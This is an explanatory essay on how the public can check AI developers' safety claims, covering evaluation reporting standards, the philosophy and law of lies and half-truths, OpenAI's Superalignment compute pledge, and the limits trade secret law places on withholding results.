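# Verifiable honesty in organisations' public statements, and the limits set by trade secrets

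## Why an organisation's word needs checking

Organisations make public statements about matters that only they can observe. A car maker reports what its engines emit, a drug company reports how a trial went, and a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) reports how a new model behaved in safety tests. Customers, investors and regulators act on these statements, usually without seeing the evidence, because the organisation holds it and part of it has commercial value. A statement is *checkable* when it is precise enough, and backed by enough accessible evidence, for someone other than the speaker to find out whether it is true.

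Two cases from older industries, both cited in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), show why an organisation's word needs checking. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions data of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models, now make safety claims in two kinds of document. Model reports (also called system cards) cover the tests they ran before release, and safety frameworks describe how they will handle dangerous abilities. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a position paper addressed to a large machine-learning conference, reports that twelve leading companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. Disclosure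 of the methods behind the claims fell over the same period. The paper cites the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose and gave the sector an average of 40 out of 100.

Suppose that a developer, Lab A, releases a model and writes:

> Before release we tested this model for dangerous cyber skills, and it stayed below our threshold.

Cyber skills are abilities useful for breaking into computer systems, and the threshold is the level at which Lab A would treat the model as dangerous. Lab A is invented, but its statement resembles many real ones. The statement may well be true, but a reader outside Lab A cannot tell whether it is.

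### What an outsider cannot see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) states that public information about AI systems rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions generalise, or whether the developer softened or withheld negative findings. This leaves at least four things unknown about Lab A's sentence.

Lab A may have tested an earlier snapshot of the model than the one it released, and earlier snapshots are often weaker. It may also have tested the model with its safeguards on. A model that refuses harmful requests can score low on a hacking test even if it is able to hack, so the score gives little evidence of what happens once someone gets round the refusals.

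Test results also depend on how hard the testers tried. Evaluators use the term *elicitation* for the prompts, tools and number of attempts used to draw out what a model can do. Much of this depends on the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. AI Lab Watch's 2025 critique, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, describes some large differences. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. AI Lab Watch picked these cases because they are bad, so they show how large the error can get without an outsider noticing, but not how large it usually is.

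Readers also cannot see the threshold. The comparison is meaningful only if Lab A set the threshold before seeing the score, because only then could the result have gone against Lab A. Some developers have given no number. AI Lab Watch points to OpenAI's statement that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string. OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have been sufficient.

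Finally, Lab A may have run other tests with worse results, or a harder form of the same test might have produced a worse result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes such a case from virology. OpenAI's report on its o3 model gave o3 and the older o1 the same score, 59%, on questions with a single correct choice. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards, so nothing suggests concealment. Still, a reader of the first result would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

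### Facts, assessments, forecasts and promises

What counts as checking depends on what kind of statement the organisation has made.

| Kind | What Lab A might write | What would count as checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "We ran forty hacking exercises on this model in March." | Records of the test, or a repeat of it by someone else |
| Assessment | "The model's cyber skills are not dangerous." | The evidence, the reasoning from it, and the result that would have led Lab A to the opposite view |
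| Forecast | "Attackers will gain little from this model in the coming year." | A comparison with events, on a date and a measure fixed in advance |
| Promise | "We will test every future model before release." | Lab A's later conduct, set against terms clear enough for a breach to show |

Lab A's sentence mixes fact with judgement, though it reads like a plain report of fact. "We tested" is a factual claim, and so is "stayed below our threshold" if the threshold is a number. If the threshold is a phrase such as "meaningful help to attackers", somebody at Lab A had to judge whether the model met it. The word "dangerous" expresses a judgement in either case. Many readers will also infer that releasing the model will do no great harm, although Lab A has not predicted that.

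Vishwarupe and colleagues similarly distinguish descriptive claims, such as a benchmark score, from normative ones, such as "safe enough". Under their rule, a claim in a research paper is normative if the paper uses it to argue that a model may go into use, that it has or has not crossed a threshold, or that the protections are adequate. Lab A's sentence would count as normative. In their assessment, normative claims have the least evidence behind them, since developers often release the questions behind an ordinary capability score but almost never publish the protocol and the reasons for the threshold behind a statement that outside testers found no dangerous ability.

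Promises raise a different difficulty. There is no conduct to inspect when they are made, so their exact wording matters more. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date". A reader can easily take that to mean a fifth of everything the company would own over the following years, which would be much more if it kept buying. Anyone checking the promise must first establish which total it refers to, and then needs internal records showing who used the machines.

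### Truth and honesty

Whether a statement is true depends on the world. Whether it is honest depends on the speaker: an honest speaker says what it believes on the evidence it has, and does not try to leave its audience with a false picture. (A half-truth, whose words are true but which misleads by leaving out a needed fact, is therefore not honest.)

An honest speaker can be wrong. Lab A may test in good faith with a poor harness, report a low score and misjudge its own model. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* argues that exaggerated claims need not come from deliberate deception, because a model's performance is hard to know. Its example is Google's PaLM, which often did worse when users prompted it to work in intermediate steps, a technique that helps most models. Readers who trusted the press release would have overrated PaLM.

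A dishonest speaker can also be right. Lab A could skip the test, publish the sentence about staying below the threshold anyway, and turn out to have a model that is bad at hacking. Meta's case is similar but milder, with no sign of dishonesty. Its model did not have dangerous cyber abilities, as AI Lab Watch notes, but the tests Meta relied on were not good evidence of this.

So repeating Lab A's test cannot settle whether Lab A was honest. To judge that, a reviewer needs test logs, dated decisions, drafts and staff accounts that show what Lab A knew when it spoke. An organisation's honesty is harder to judge than a single person's, because the engineer who ran the test and the manager who approved the sentence may have known different things. Brundage and colleagues propose a scheme for auditing AI developers with four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out significant deception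 by the company, as well as error, only at the highest level, and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible.

### Where the idea of verifiable claims comes from

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles. The principles were not binding, outsiders could not tell whether conduct matched them, and critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020), which followed a workshop in April 2019, argued that developers should move beyond principles and make claims that others could hold them to. It defined verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely the claims are to be true. This definition allows for uncertainty but excludes statements that no evidence could count against. According to the paper, many claims about AI development were too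 vague to assess on the information available. Much of the subject consists of promises. Five of the paper's six sample claims begin, in substance, with "we will", and only one, that the developer's cloud services are secure, describes the present.

They sorted the means of checking under three headings:

- *Institutional* mechanisms act on people and their incentives. In third-party auditing, for example, an independent auditor gets privileged access to private information and assesses whether the developer's claims are accurate.
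- *Software* mechanisms yield evidence about a particular system. An audit trail records how developers built and used it, so that an investigator can trace the steps that led to an accident.
- *Hardware* mechanisms rest on the machines themselves. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that runs a program privately and signs a record of what it ran, can support a claim that a service protects its users' data.

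*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledged that these tools have limits. Narrow properties are easier to verify than general ones, but the public mostly cares about the general ones. For example, a score on one safety measure is far easier to confirm than overall safety. Even when a check becomes possible, people may not demand it. And if a check exposes a false claim, the people harmed by that claim may lack the power to get anything corrected.

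Miles Brundage, one of its authors, argued in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* (2024) that developers urgently need credible ways to show that their work is benign, meaning that it poses no significant danger to third parties. One of his conditions is that a developer's statements about evaluating and reducing risk be "complete and accurate". This is stricter than the 2020 definition, because Lab A's sentence could be falsifiable and true but still incomplete if Lab A had left out a worse result from another test.

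Another reason he gave for wanting such signals was that a developer that can see its rivals taking precautions has less reason to cut corners to keep up. But the signals have to withstand attempts to cheat, and his example was a lab that deceptively chooses which model to show its auditors. One remedy he suggested was rewarding people who report false claims. He thought no testing before release had come close to the standard he was describing.

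### Lab A's statement as a checkable claim

A version of the Lab A statement that others could check might run as follows, with invented details:

> Between 2 and 13 March we gave Model A, build 7, forty professional-level hacking exercises. Build 7 is the version we released on 6 April, except that we switched off its refusals for the test. The model had ten attempts at each exercise, with a command line and a code editor. On 10 February, before any testing, we set our threshold at twenty exercises solved at least once. The model solved eleven. The annex gives the results of the two other cyber tests we ran in the same period. Reviewer R, whom we paid, saw the full logs, the harness and the dated threshold document, and confirms this paragraph.

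Most of these items have a counterpart in STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological skills. McCaslin and colleagues, who drew it up, expect it to extend easily to cyber. A report that follows the standard includes the exact version tested, the safeguards active at the time, the elicitation methods and the number of runs. It also covers what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether the developer registered in advance the conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

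Real reports have fallen short of this standard. Reed and colleagues compared it with the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. None gave full details of elicitation or concrete conditions that would overturn its conclusions about capability. The account of any single test generally met, at most, slightly more than half of the criteria that applied to it. The count was 11 of 20 for one test in the o3 report and at most 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. Across the three reports, however, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met for at least one test, which suggests that meeting much of the standard would require only what at least one developer already does.

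The last sentence of the rewritten version states who can confirm the claim, who paid and what the reviewer saw. These details are often missing too. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and their access to the model. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether the check was independent.

The new paragraph is also narrower than the old sentence, because it no longer calls anything dangerous. The choice of twenty solved exercises as the threshold is still a judgement, and Lab A would have to argue for it separately, with reasons that a specialist could dispute.

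### The facts that a competitor wants

Disclosing some of the added details does Lab A almost no harm, because rivals gain little from knowing the date of the test or the number of exercises solved. Disclosing the harness could do more harm. A method that gets more out of a model in a test may also make a better product, so Lab A may hold the harness as a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because others do not have it. The exercises are sensitive for other reasons, because publishing them could help attackers and could spoil the test if the questions ended up in the training data of later models.

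*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* accepted that developers have good reasons to protect commercial secrets, but described a problem when those reasons become a motive for evading scrutiny. Outsiders cannot tell legitimate secrecy from evasion. Brundage considers the conflict between verification and secrecy inherent, since the information needed to show that AI work is benign may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. He does not think verification is hopeless, and cites the routine inspections of chemical factories, in which inspectors look for weapons production while protecting the owners' industrial secrets. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a comparable, small-scale arrangement for AI developers, in which the developer leaves dangerous details out of its public report, gives them to an independent third party, and publishes that party's statement.

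Under such an arrangement, the reader has to trust the reviewer instead of Lab A. It works only if the reviewer sees the parts that matter, including the harness, which Lab A has the strongest commercial reason to keep secret. Elicitation also made the difference between 5% and 100% on Meta's test.

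## Lies, half-truths, omissions and sales talk

Lab A's original sentence about its cyber test left out the harness, the threshold and any other tests the company had run. Some of these omissions may protect a trade secret, and others may hide a bad result. Whether an omission makes the sentence dishonest depends on what Lab A believed and what a reader would conclude from the sentence. Philosophers and courts have developed distinctions that help with both questions.

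### Lying, misleading and keeping quiet

Philosophers disagree on how to define lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition is that a lie is a statement made to someone else by a speaker who believes it is false and intends that person to believe it. The audience can be the general public, so a company's published report can contain lies.

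On this definition, a lie need not be false. In a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his captors by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. By chance, the comrade is there. The prisoner has still lied, because he believed what he said was false.

People can also mislead while saying only what they believe. In another of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such an answer a palter, or simply misleading, and the standard definition of lying does not cover it. Some writers prefer a broader definition that counts any statement made to deceive as a lie. The standard definition is more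 useful for checking claims, because showing what a speaker believed requires different evidence from showing what a true sentence led readers to think.

A half-truth misleads through what it leaves out. If Lab A ran two cyber tests and the model crossed the threshold on one of them, a report that describes only the other test is a half-truth. Benchmark scores can mislead in the same way.

On the standard definition, a pure omission cannot be a lie because it involves no statement. Silence counts as a statement only where the speaker and the audience already understand it as one. In *People v. Meza*, a Californian case from 1987, a prospective juror kept silent and did not raise his hand when the court questioned the group. The court treated his silence as a "no" and found him guilty of perjury. Silence can also deceive without being a lie. The philosopher Joseph Ellin, quoted in *Joseph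 Ellin's Definition of Lying*, counts deliberately withholding information as deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion.

Sales talk is praise too vague to be true or false. Lawyers call it puffery, and US courts generally do not hold sellers liable for it because the courts assume no reasonable buyer would rely on it. For example, "industry-leading safety testing" is sales talk, but "more hours of safety testing than any other developer" is a factual claim that someone with access to the records could check.

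Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) describes bullshitters as speakers who do not care whether what they say is true, unlike liars, who keep track of the truth in order to lead others away from it. The standard definition of lying excludes bullshit because the speaker does not believe the statement is false. Some philosophers think this makes the definition too narrow. Seana Shiffrin, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that people lie when they assert a claim without qualification but have no view on whether it is true. Organisations are prone to this because many people handle a public statement, and each can assume that someone else has checked it.

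The table gives a version of Lab A's statement for each kind.

| Kind | What Lab A publishes | The facts inside Lab A |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | "The model stayed below our cyber threshold." | The managers who approved the sentence know that the model crossed it |
| Misleading with true words | "Our February tests found no dangerous cyber skills." | This is true of an early build, and Lab A hopes readers will take it to describe the released model |
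| Half-truth | "We gave the model forty hacking exercises, and it stayed below our threshold." | The model crossed the threshold on a second, harder test |
| Pure omission | A model report on other subjects, with nothing about cyber | Lab A ran cyber tests and got a worrying result |
| Sales talk | "Our model sets a new standard for responsible AI." | No test result would make the sentence true or false |
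| Indifference to truth | "The model stayed below our cyber threshold." | The writer copied the sentence from the previous model's report and asked nobody whether it still held |

### Whether misleading is less wrong than lying

Many people think it is better to mislead someone than to lie to them. One reason is that a liar abuses trust in a particular way, an idea behind several definitions of lying reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan call lying a breach of faith. Charles Fried describes it as a promise made and broken at the same moment, because the speaker implicitly assures the listener that a false statement is true. Mary gave John no false assurance about Valentino's health. Another reason is that John drew the wrong conclusion himself and could have asked a second question, so he is partly responsible for his mistake.

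Jennifer Saul rejects the general preference for misleading over lying in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). In one example, George wants to kill Frieda, who has a severe peanut allergy, and cooks her dinner in peanut oil. Frieda asks whether he put any peanuts in the meal, and he truthfully says no. It is hard to believe that George behaved any better than if he had lied. Saul does think that the choice between lying and misleading can reveal something about a person's character, and she makes exceptions for special settings such as a courtroom. Holger Baumann's *Gibt es einen moralisch relevanten Unterschied zwischen Lügen und Irreführen?* (2015) notes that the philosopher Bernard Williams also criticised this preference, and argues against both Williams and Saul.

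The case for judging misleading but literally true statements more leniently than lies is weaker when an organisation addresses the public than in private conversation. A reader of a model report usually cannot ask follow-up questions, and would not know to ask about a test the report left out, so it makes little sense to hold that reader partly responsible for the false conclusion. The argument from trust still has some force, because readers can rely on the literal wording of a company that avoids outright falsehoods. But they would have to read every sentence as a lawyer would, and most people do not.

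Half-truths are also harder to catch than lies. A reviewer who checks each sentence of Lab A's report against the logs would catch a lie about the forty exercises but miss the half-truth, since everything in it is accurate. To find the half-truth, the reviewer has to ask what other tests Lab A ran.

### What it is for an organisation to lie

The standard definition of lying depends on what the speaker believes and intends, but a company speaks through its staff, who may know different things. Suppose the engineers at Lab A know that the model crossed the threshold, and a press officer who hasn't been told announces that it stayed below. The press officer is sincere and the engineers have said nothing in public, so no individual has made a statement they believed to be false, but it is unclear whether Lab A has.

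Whether an organisation is lying depends on what it means for a group to believe something. Margaret Gilbert, in *On Social Facts* (1989), argued that a group believes what its members jointly accept, meaning what they openly agree to treat as the group's view, whatever each privately thinks. This fits many ordinary cases, such as a hiring committee concluding that a candidate is the best available even though that candidate was nobody's first choice.

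Jennifer Lackey, in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), objects that the joint acceptance view makes it too easy for a group to avoid lying. She imagines a tobacco company whose directors all know that smoking is addictive and harmful. For financial reasons, they agree on an official company position that smoking is neither, and they publish this in their advertising. On the joint acceptance view, the company believes its official position, so the advertisements are not lies, which Lackey thinks is clearly the wrong result.

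On her own account, a group lies when it states something it believes to be false and intends to be deceptive in stating it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her definition of individual lying has the same structure, and concealing information can count as being deceptive. An authorised spokesperson can make the group's statement without personally believing or disbelieving it. What the group believes depends on its *operative members*, roughly those whose position gives them a say in the matter. The group believes something if a significant share of them believe it and their reasons for doing so fit together.

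How the two accounts judge the press officer's announcement depends on how far the engineers' knowledge had travelled:

- **The managers knew.** The engineers told the managers responsible for the release, who approved the announcement anyway. On Lackey's account Lab A lied, because its operative members believed the claim was false and meant to hide the result. On the joint acceptance view it matters what the managers had agreed. If they had adopted "below the threshold" as the company's position, Lab A did not lie. If a safety committee had formally accepted the engineers' report and nobody had withdrawn it, the announcement contradicted Lab A's own view and was a lie.
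- **The managers did not know.** The result never left the engineering team. Lackey's account then turns on whether the engineers were operative members on questions of safety. If they were not, Lab A did not believe its claim was false and so did not lie. The joint acceptance view also finds no lie, unless the company had adopted the engineers' result in some other way.

Lackey's account handles deliberate deception better than the joint acceptance view, under which a company could protect itself by never holding a meeting to accept the bad result. But her account relies on "a significant share", which is vague, and a company could argue at length about which staff were operative.

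Under both accounts, then, Lab A may not have lied if its managers stayed ignorant, but it would be odd to call it honest. It told the public about a test without asking the engineers who ran it, which comes close to the indifference Frankfurt described. As a simple precaution, the lab could have those engineers sign the public wording before release. Their signatures would also help record who knew what, which a later reviewer would need to apply either account of group belief.

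### Silence and half-truths in US securities law

In two rulings on securities law, which governs shares and similar investments, the US Supreme Court clearly distinguished omissions that are deceptive from those that are not.

*Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court ruling, concerned a company that owned storage terminals for liquids, including a fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations body adopted a rule that would cap sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued Macquarie.

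Federal regulations required Macquarie to describe known trends that were likely to have a material effect on its income. Moab sued Macquarie under a different provision, Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits untrue statements of material fact and the omission of material facts needed to keep the "statements made" from being misleading. The Court held that the ban on omissions covers half-truths but not pure omissions, because a missing fact breaks the rule only if it makes a statement misleading. Justice Sotomayor gave the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing to his parents is a pure omission, while telling them he had dessert is a half-truth. Her other example of a half-truth was a seller of land who mentions two new roads that may run near the property but not a third that might cut through it.

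On this reasoning, a Lab A report is a pure omission if it says nothing about cyber, but may be a half-truth if it describes the easier test and leaves out the harder one. The Court did not say how much a speaker must add after raising a subject, and it expressly declined to decide when a statement misleads as a half-truth or what counts as a "statement made".

Companies must still disclose what the law requires after the ruling. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, can still enforce its disclosure rules, and Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 creates liability when a company leaves required facts out of a registration statement, the document it files before offering securities to the public. But a ban on half-truths alone gives a company a reason to say less, since a missing fact could make any additional statement misleading. If lawmakers want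 companies to report bad test results, they need to require it directly and give someone the power to enforce it.

### When a sincere opinion misleads

Much of what AI developers publish about safety is opinion. A company might argue that "We believe the risk is very low" is false only if the company does not believe it, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The US government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug manufacturers, and investors sued under Section 11.

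In *Omnicare*, the Supreme Court held that an opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. A summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015), describes two ways an opinion can still create liability. The company may not have sincerely held the opinion, or it may have held it but left out material facts about how it had looked into the matter or what it knew that conflict with what a reasonable investor would understand from the statement.

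Omnicare argued that a sincere opinion could not involve a material omission. The ABA Journal's *Misleading corporate statements of opinion can be basis for investor suits* reports Justice Kagan's answer that a reasonable investor may take an opinion to convey facts about how the speaker formed it. In her examples, a company says it believes its conduct is lawful. The statement could mislead investors if the company had not consulted a lawyer, as they would expect, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite.

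The Court set limits to this. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal's (2015) summary of the ruling, an opinion does not mislead simply because the company knows of a fact that points the other way, since reasonable investors do not expect every fact to support it. In Kagan's example, a company whose six senior lawyers approved a practice would not necessarily have to mention that a single junior lawyer had doubts about it. Whether an opinion misleads also depends on the surrounding text.

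Applied to Lab A's "we believe the risk is very low", with the reader in place of the investor, the test might work out as follows:

| What Lab A knew and did not disclose | Whether the sincere opinion would mislead |
|---|---|
| It had run no relevant tests | Yes, because readers would assume that the opinion rested on some testing |
| It had tested only an early, weaker build | Probably, unless the report said so or later evidence covered the released model |
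| The head of its cyber testing team had concluded that the risk was high | Probably, because readers would assume that the opinion reflected the company's own expert advice |
| One junior researcher disagreed with six senior ones | Probably not |
| One of twelve tests gave a somewhat worse result | This would depend on how important the test was and on what the report said about the others |

These answers assume that readers know roughly how a careful developer forms such an opinion. Investors know what it means to consult a lawyer, but AI development has fewer settled expectations about how much testing a developer should do before saying that a model's risk is low. Lab A could therefore claim that its readers had assumed too much. It could avoid this dispute by stating which tests its opinion was based on, which build it tested, and whether its own experts disagreed.

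A factual claim can be false even if the sentence containing it begins with "we believe". If Lab A writes "We believe the risk is very low because the model stayed below the threshold on every test", but the model crossed the threshold on one test, the sentence contains a false statement of fact.

These rules protect investors, not the general public. Only people who bought securities covered by a registration statement can sue under Section 11, and only people who bought or sold securities can bring private claims under Rule 10b-5. A hospital hit by a cyberattack using Lab A's model could not sue under either, even if Lab A had described the risk dishonestly. The rules also cover only what is material to an investor, so a danger to third parties counts only to the extent that it might affect the value of the investment. California has separately banned misleading safety statements by large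 AI developers. The question in *Omnicare* of what a reasonable reader would assume about the basis of an opinion is still a good test of honesty, whether or not anyone can sue.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

OpenAI's pledge of computing power (*compute*) shows how these distinctions apply to a promise. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new OpenAI team that would try to work out, within four years, how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote the announcement and led the team.

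OpenAI stated the pledge in two ways. In the opening paragraph, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". In a later paragraph, it spread the 20% "over the next four years" and assigned it to solving superintelligence alignment. There it also called the new team its main bet on basic research, but said it expected "many teams to contribute".

Many readers understood the pledge to be simpler and larger than its wording. Liron Shapira's opinion piece in The Information that month, *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*, described it as 20% of OpenAI's compute for the Superalignment team. The South China Morning Post wrote of 20% of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which a reader could take to include machines it had not yet bought. According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent'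 AI* (2023), Leike himself posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", without the words "secured to date".

A fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could be much less than a fifth of what it owned in 2027. Suppose, for illustration, that it had 100 units in July 2023 and 1,000 by 2027. The promise would then be worth 20 units on the first reading, or 2% of the 2027 total, and 200 units on the second. The timing was also unclear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source familiar with the team's work who said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. At 5% a year, the team in the example would get five units at a time, a fortieth of the 200 a reader might have expected by 2027.

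OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and company leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more. OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment. In a later New Yorker investigation, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team put its share at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI had reserved better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputed.

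The New Yorker's figure does not by itself show a broken promise, because it is a share of the company's compute, while the pledge was a share of what OpenAI had secured by a specific date. Kahn's sources did compare the team's compute with the promised share, and all said it fell far short, although one disagreed with the others about when the problems began. Leike's public complaint, on leaving, that his team had at times been "struggling for compute" supports their account. OpenAI has not published usage records that would settle the matter.

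Even if every source is right, the pledge's wording gives OpenAI a defence. The four years do not end until July 2027, and OpenAI did not specify how much compute it would provide in any one year. The longer version of the pledge also did not reserve all of the compute for a single team. In 2024 OpenAI told a group of US senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team". The claim that it covered company-wide safety work is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which assigned the compute to superintelligence alignment and described work on the safety of current models as separate. The claim that the compute was not meant for just one team has some support in the phrase about many teams.

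Whether OpenAI made the pledge dishonestly depends on what the company believed at the time. Leike's later complaints suggest that he had expected the compute to arrive. But according to the New Yorker passage that Mowshowitz quotes, when Leike raised the shortage with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she told him the pledge had never been realistic. If the executives who controlled the computing budget already thought so in July 2023, the case would resemble the press officer's, in that the people who wrote the statement were sincere but better-informed colleagues let it go out. On Lackey's account those executives would be operative members, and OpenAI may have made a promise it did not believe it would keep. The reported remark does not show when Murati reached that view or whether others shared it, so the evidence does not establish a lie.

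The stronger case is that OpenAI was at fault for leaving the misreading uncorrected. A speaker cannot correct every careless summary of its words, and close readers could see the phrase "secured to date". That is a fair defence against a complaint about one newspaper article, but a weaker one when the speaker's own shortened wording encourages the error, when the speaker knows that people are relying on it, and when one sentence would correct it. OpenAI also stood to gain from the larger reading, since a generous pledge helps attract and keep researchers. Leike told the New Yorker that the new team had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

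By 2024 OpenAI almost certainly knew about the problem. The senators had asked whether it would honour its promise of 20% of "its computing resources", which is the larger reading of the promise. OpenAI replied that it had promised at least 20% of the resources "we had secured", over several years, and that it was keeping the promise. The past tense of "had secured" was accurate, but OpenAI did not tell the senators that their question described a much bigger promise than the one it claimed to be keeping. The reply was therefore a half-truth, and it was dishonest if its drafters noticed the difference.

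## What a trade secret is and what it can cover

OpenAI could have corrected the senators' misreading without revealing anything useful to a rival. Correcting a misleading statement is harder when the missing fact has commercial value, as the design of Lab A's harness may. Trade secret law determines which such facts a company can protect in court, and its tests exclude several things a company might prefer not to publish.

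### The legal tests

An official must examine a patent application before granting a patent, but a trade secret exists as soon as the information meets the legal definition. A court checks whether the information qualifies only if there is a dispute. When Lab A writes "trade secret" in a model report, probably nobody outside the company has tested that claim.

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade secret owners sue in federal court. The definition in the U.S. Code (2021) covers almost any financial, scientific or technical information, in any form, that meets certain tests. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for the western states, divides these tests into three elements. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which member states implement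 in national law, has three similar elements.

| Element | United States | European Union | Lab A's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Others who could profit from the information do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means | People who normally deal with such information do not generally know it or have ready access to it, as a whole or in its exact arrangement | Probably secret if the combination of tools and prompts is Lab A's own, even if each part is public |
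| Value | It has independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret | It has commercial value because it is secret | Valuable if a rival could use it to build a better product |
| Protection | The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret | The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret | Protected if Lab A restricts access and binds its staff to confidentiality |

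Under both definitions, secrecy depends on what people in the trade know. A testing technique that every large developer already uses is not a trade secret, even if no reader of a model report has heard of it.

Neither law gives the owner a monopoly. Lawful ways to learn a secret under the directive include discovering it independently and testing a product on the market, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. US law also permits reverse engineering. A rival that buys access to Lab A's model and measures its hacking skill has therefore not stolen a trade secret, although its contract with Lab A may forbid the test. This makes a released model's abilities hard to claim as a trade secret. The harness is easier to protect because it never leaves the company.

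### Other reasons for keeping information back

Companies also withhold information that is not a trade secret, for reasons that carry different weight.

A contract can restrict information that has no commercial value. It binds only the people who signed it, and they can release each other. If Lab A's contract with an outside tester forbids publishing the results, Lab A can usually agree to lift the ban. Saying that it "cannot" share the results would be misleading if Lab A wrote the ban itself and has not tried to remove it.

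Security-sensitive details, such as a working method for breaking into a hospital's network, could help someone harm third parties. They remain dangerous even if every rival already has them, so their commercial value is irrelevant. Lab A also has a duty to the people described in personal data, such as users' conversations with a model. It cannot waive that duty for its own convenience, but it can often publish totals that identify nobody.

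A fact can embarrass an organisation without being a trade secret. Suppose Lab A's records show that a manager overruled the head of cyber testing. A rival could quote the record but could not use it to improve a product. The US Supreme Court drew this distinction in a footnote to *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data. It reasoned that when published data reveal a product's harmful side effects and sales fall as a result, the owner has not lost a trade secret.

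European law is slightly less clear on this point. Under the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, likely harm to the owner's business or financial interests is a sign of commercial value. A company could argue that this covers an embarrassing report. It would still have to show that the report was valuable because it was secret, and the directive also has exceptions for free expression and for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

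A single document can contain all of these. Lab A's test log might include a description of the harness, a working attack, the testers' names and a bad result. Protecting the harness may justify withholding some pages of the log, but not the result.

### Why a secret does not excuse a false claim

The case for allowing secrecy about methods but not falsehood about results has four premises:

1. Trade secret law protects an owner against misappropriation, which means that someone else acquires, uses or discloses the secret improperly.
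2. It does not oblige the owner to stay silent. An owner may publish its own secret, or part of it, whenever it likes.
3. It gives the owner no licence to deceive.
4. A hazard can usually be stated without the recipe.

The three premises about law are enough to rule out a false claim, because Lab A can protect its harness by declining to describe it and does not need to misreport the score. The premise about hazards also supports the conclusion that Lab A can rarely cite the harness as a reason for leaving out the danger.

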